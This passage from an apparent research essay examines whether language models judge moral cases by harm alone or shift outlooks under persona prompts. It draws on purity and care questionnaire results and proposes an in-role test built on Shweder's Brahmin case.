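If the model has a harm-centered default, its answers should stay much the same under different neutral wordings. When it plays a character, it should still give too much weight to care and too little to purity. A model playing a devout character should talk about purity but still judge unfamiliar cases mainly by who gets hurt. If instead the prompt selects among several outlooks, small changes in wording could change the default answers a good deal. Each outlook should also be consistent, so a character who endorses purity in the questionnaire should also condemn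 new impure acts, including harmless ones.

The evidence is mixed. Care scores hardly changed when models took on different political roles, and the country estimates overstated care and understated purity, as the harm-centered reading predicts. But the models' default answers are evidence against that reading. The pooled models in Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' study agreed with purity statements more than human conservatives did, Qwen3-14B scored well above Norwegians on purity, and reversing a scale considerably changed the profiles of both Gemma and Qwen. Models seem to have default tendencies, but these differ between models and instruments, and few of them look like concern for harm alone.

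Exaggerated characters don't favor either reading. They could be a sign of shallow imitation, but a model could also have learned them from what people write about their political opponents. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's characters judge new cases consistently, which is where the two readings differ most.

Models can discuss purity when asked, so the low weight they give it by default isn't due to ignorance of the concept. The witness dilemmas showed the same for loyalty. A company can therefore change how much weight its chatbot gives to purity by adding a sentence to the prompt. But the resulting answers may not be the chatbot's own moral judgments, just as an atheist anthropologist's predictions of what a Brahmin will condemn aren't hers.

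A model's ability to play a role also doesn't show that purity is separate from harm within that role. Suppose a model plays one of Shweder's Brahmin interviewees and condemns the son who ate chicken soon after his father's death. It may be condemning the pollution itself or the harm to the father's soul. A researcher could ask the model, still in the role, who is worse off because of the meal, and then add that the father's soul has already reached the afterlife safely. If the model condemned the son just as strongly and named no other victim, the character would be judging by more than harm.
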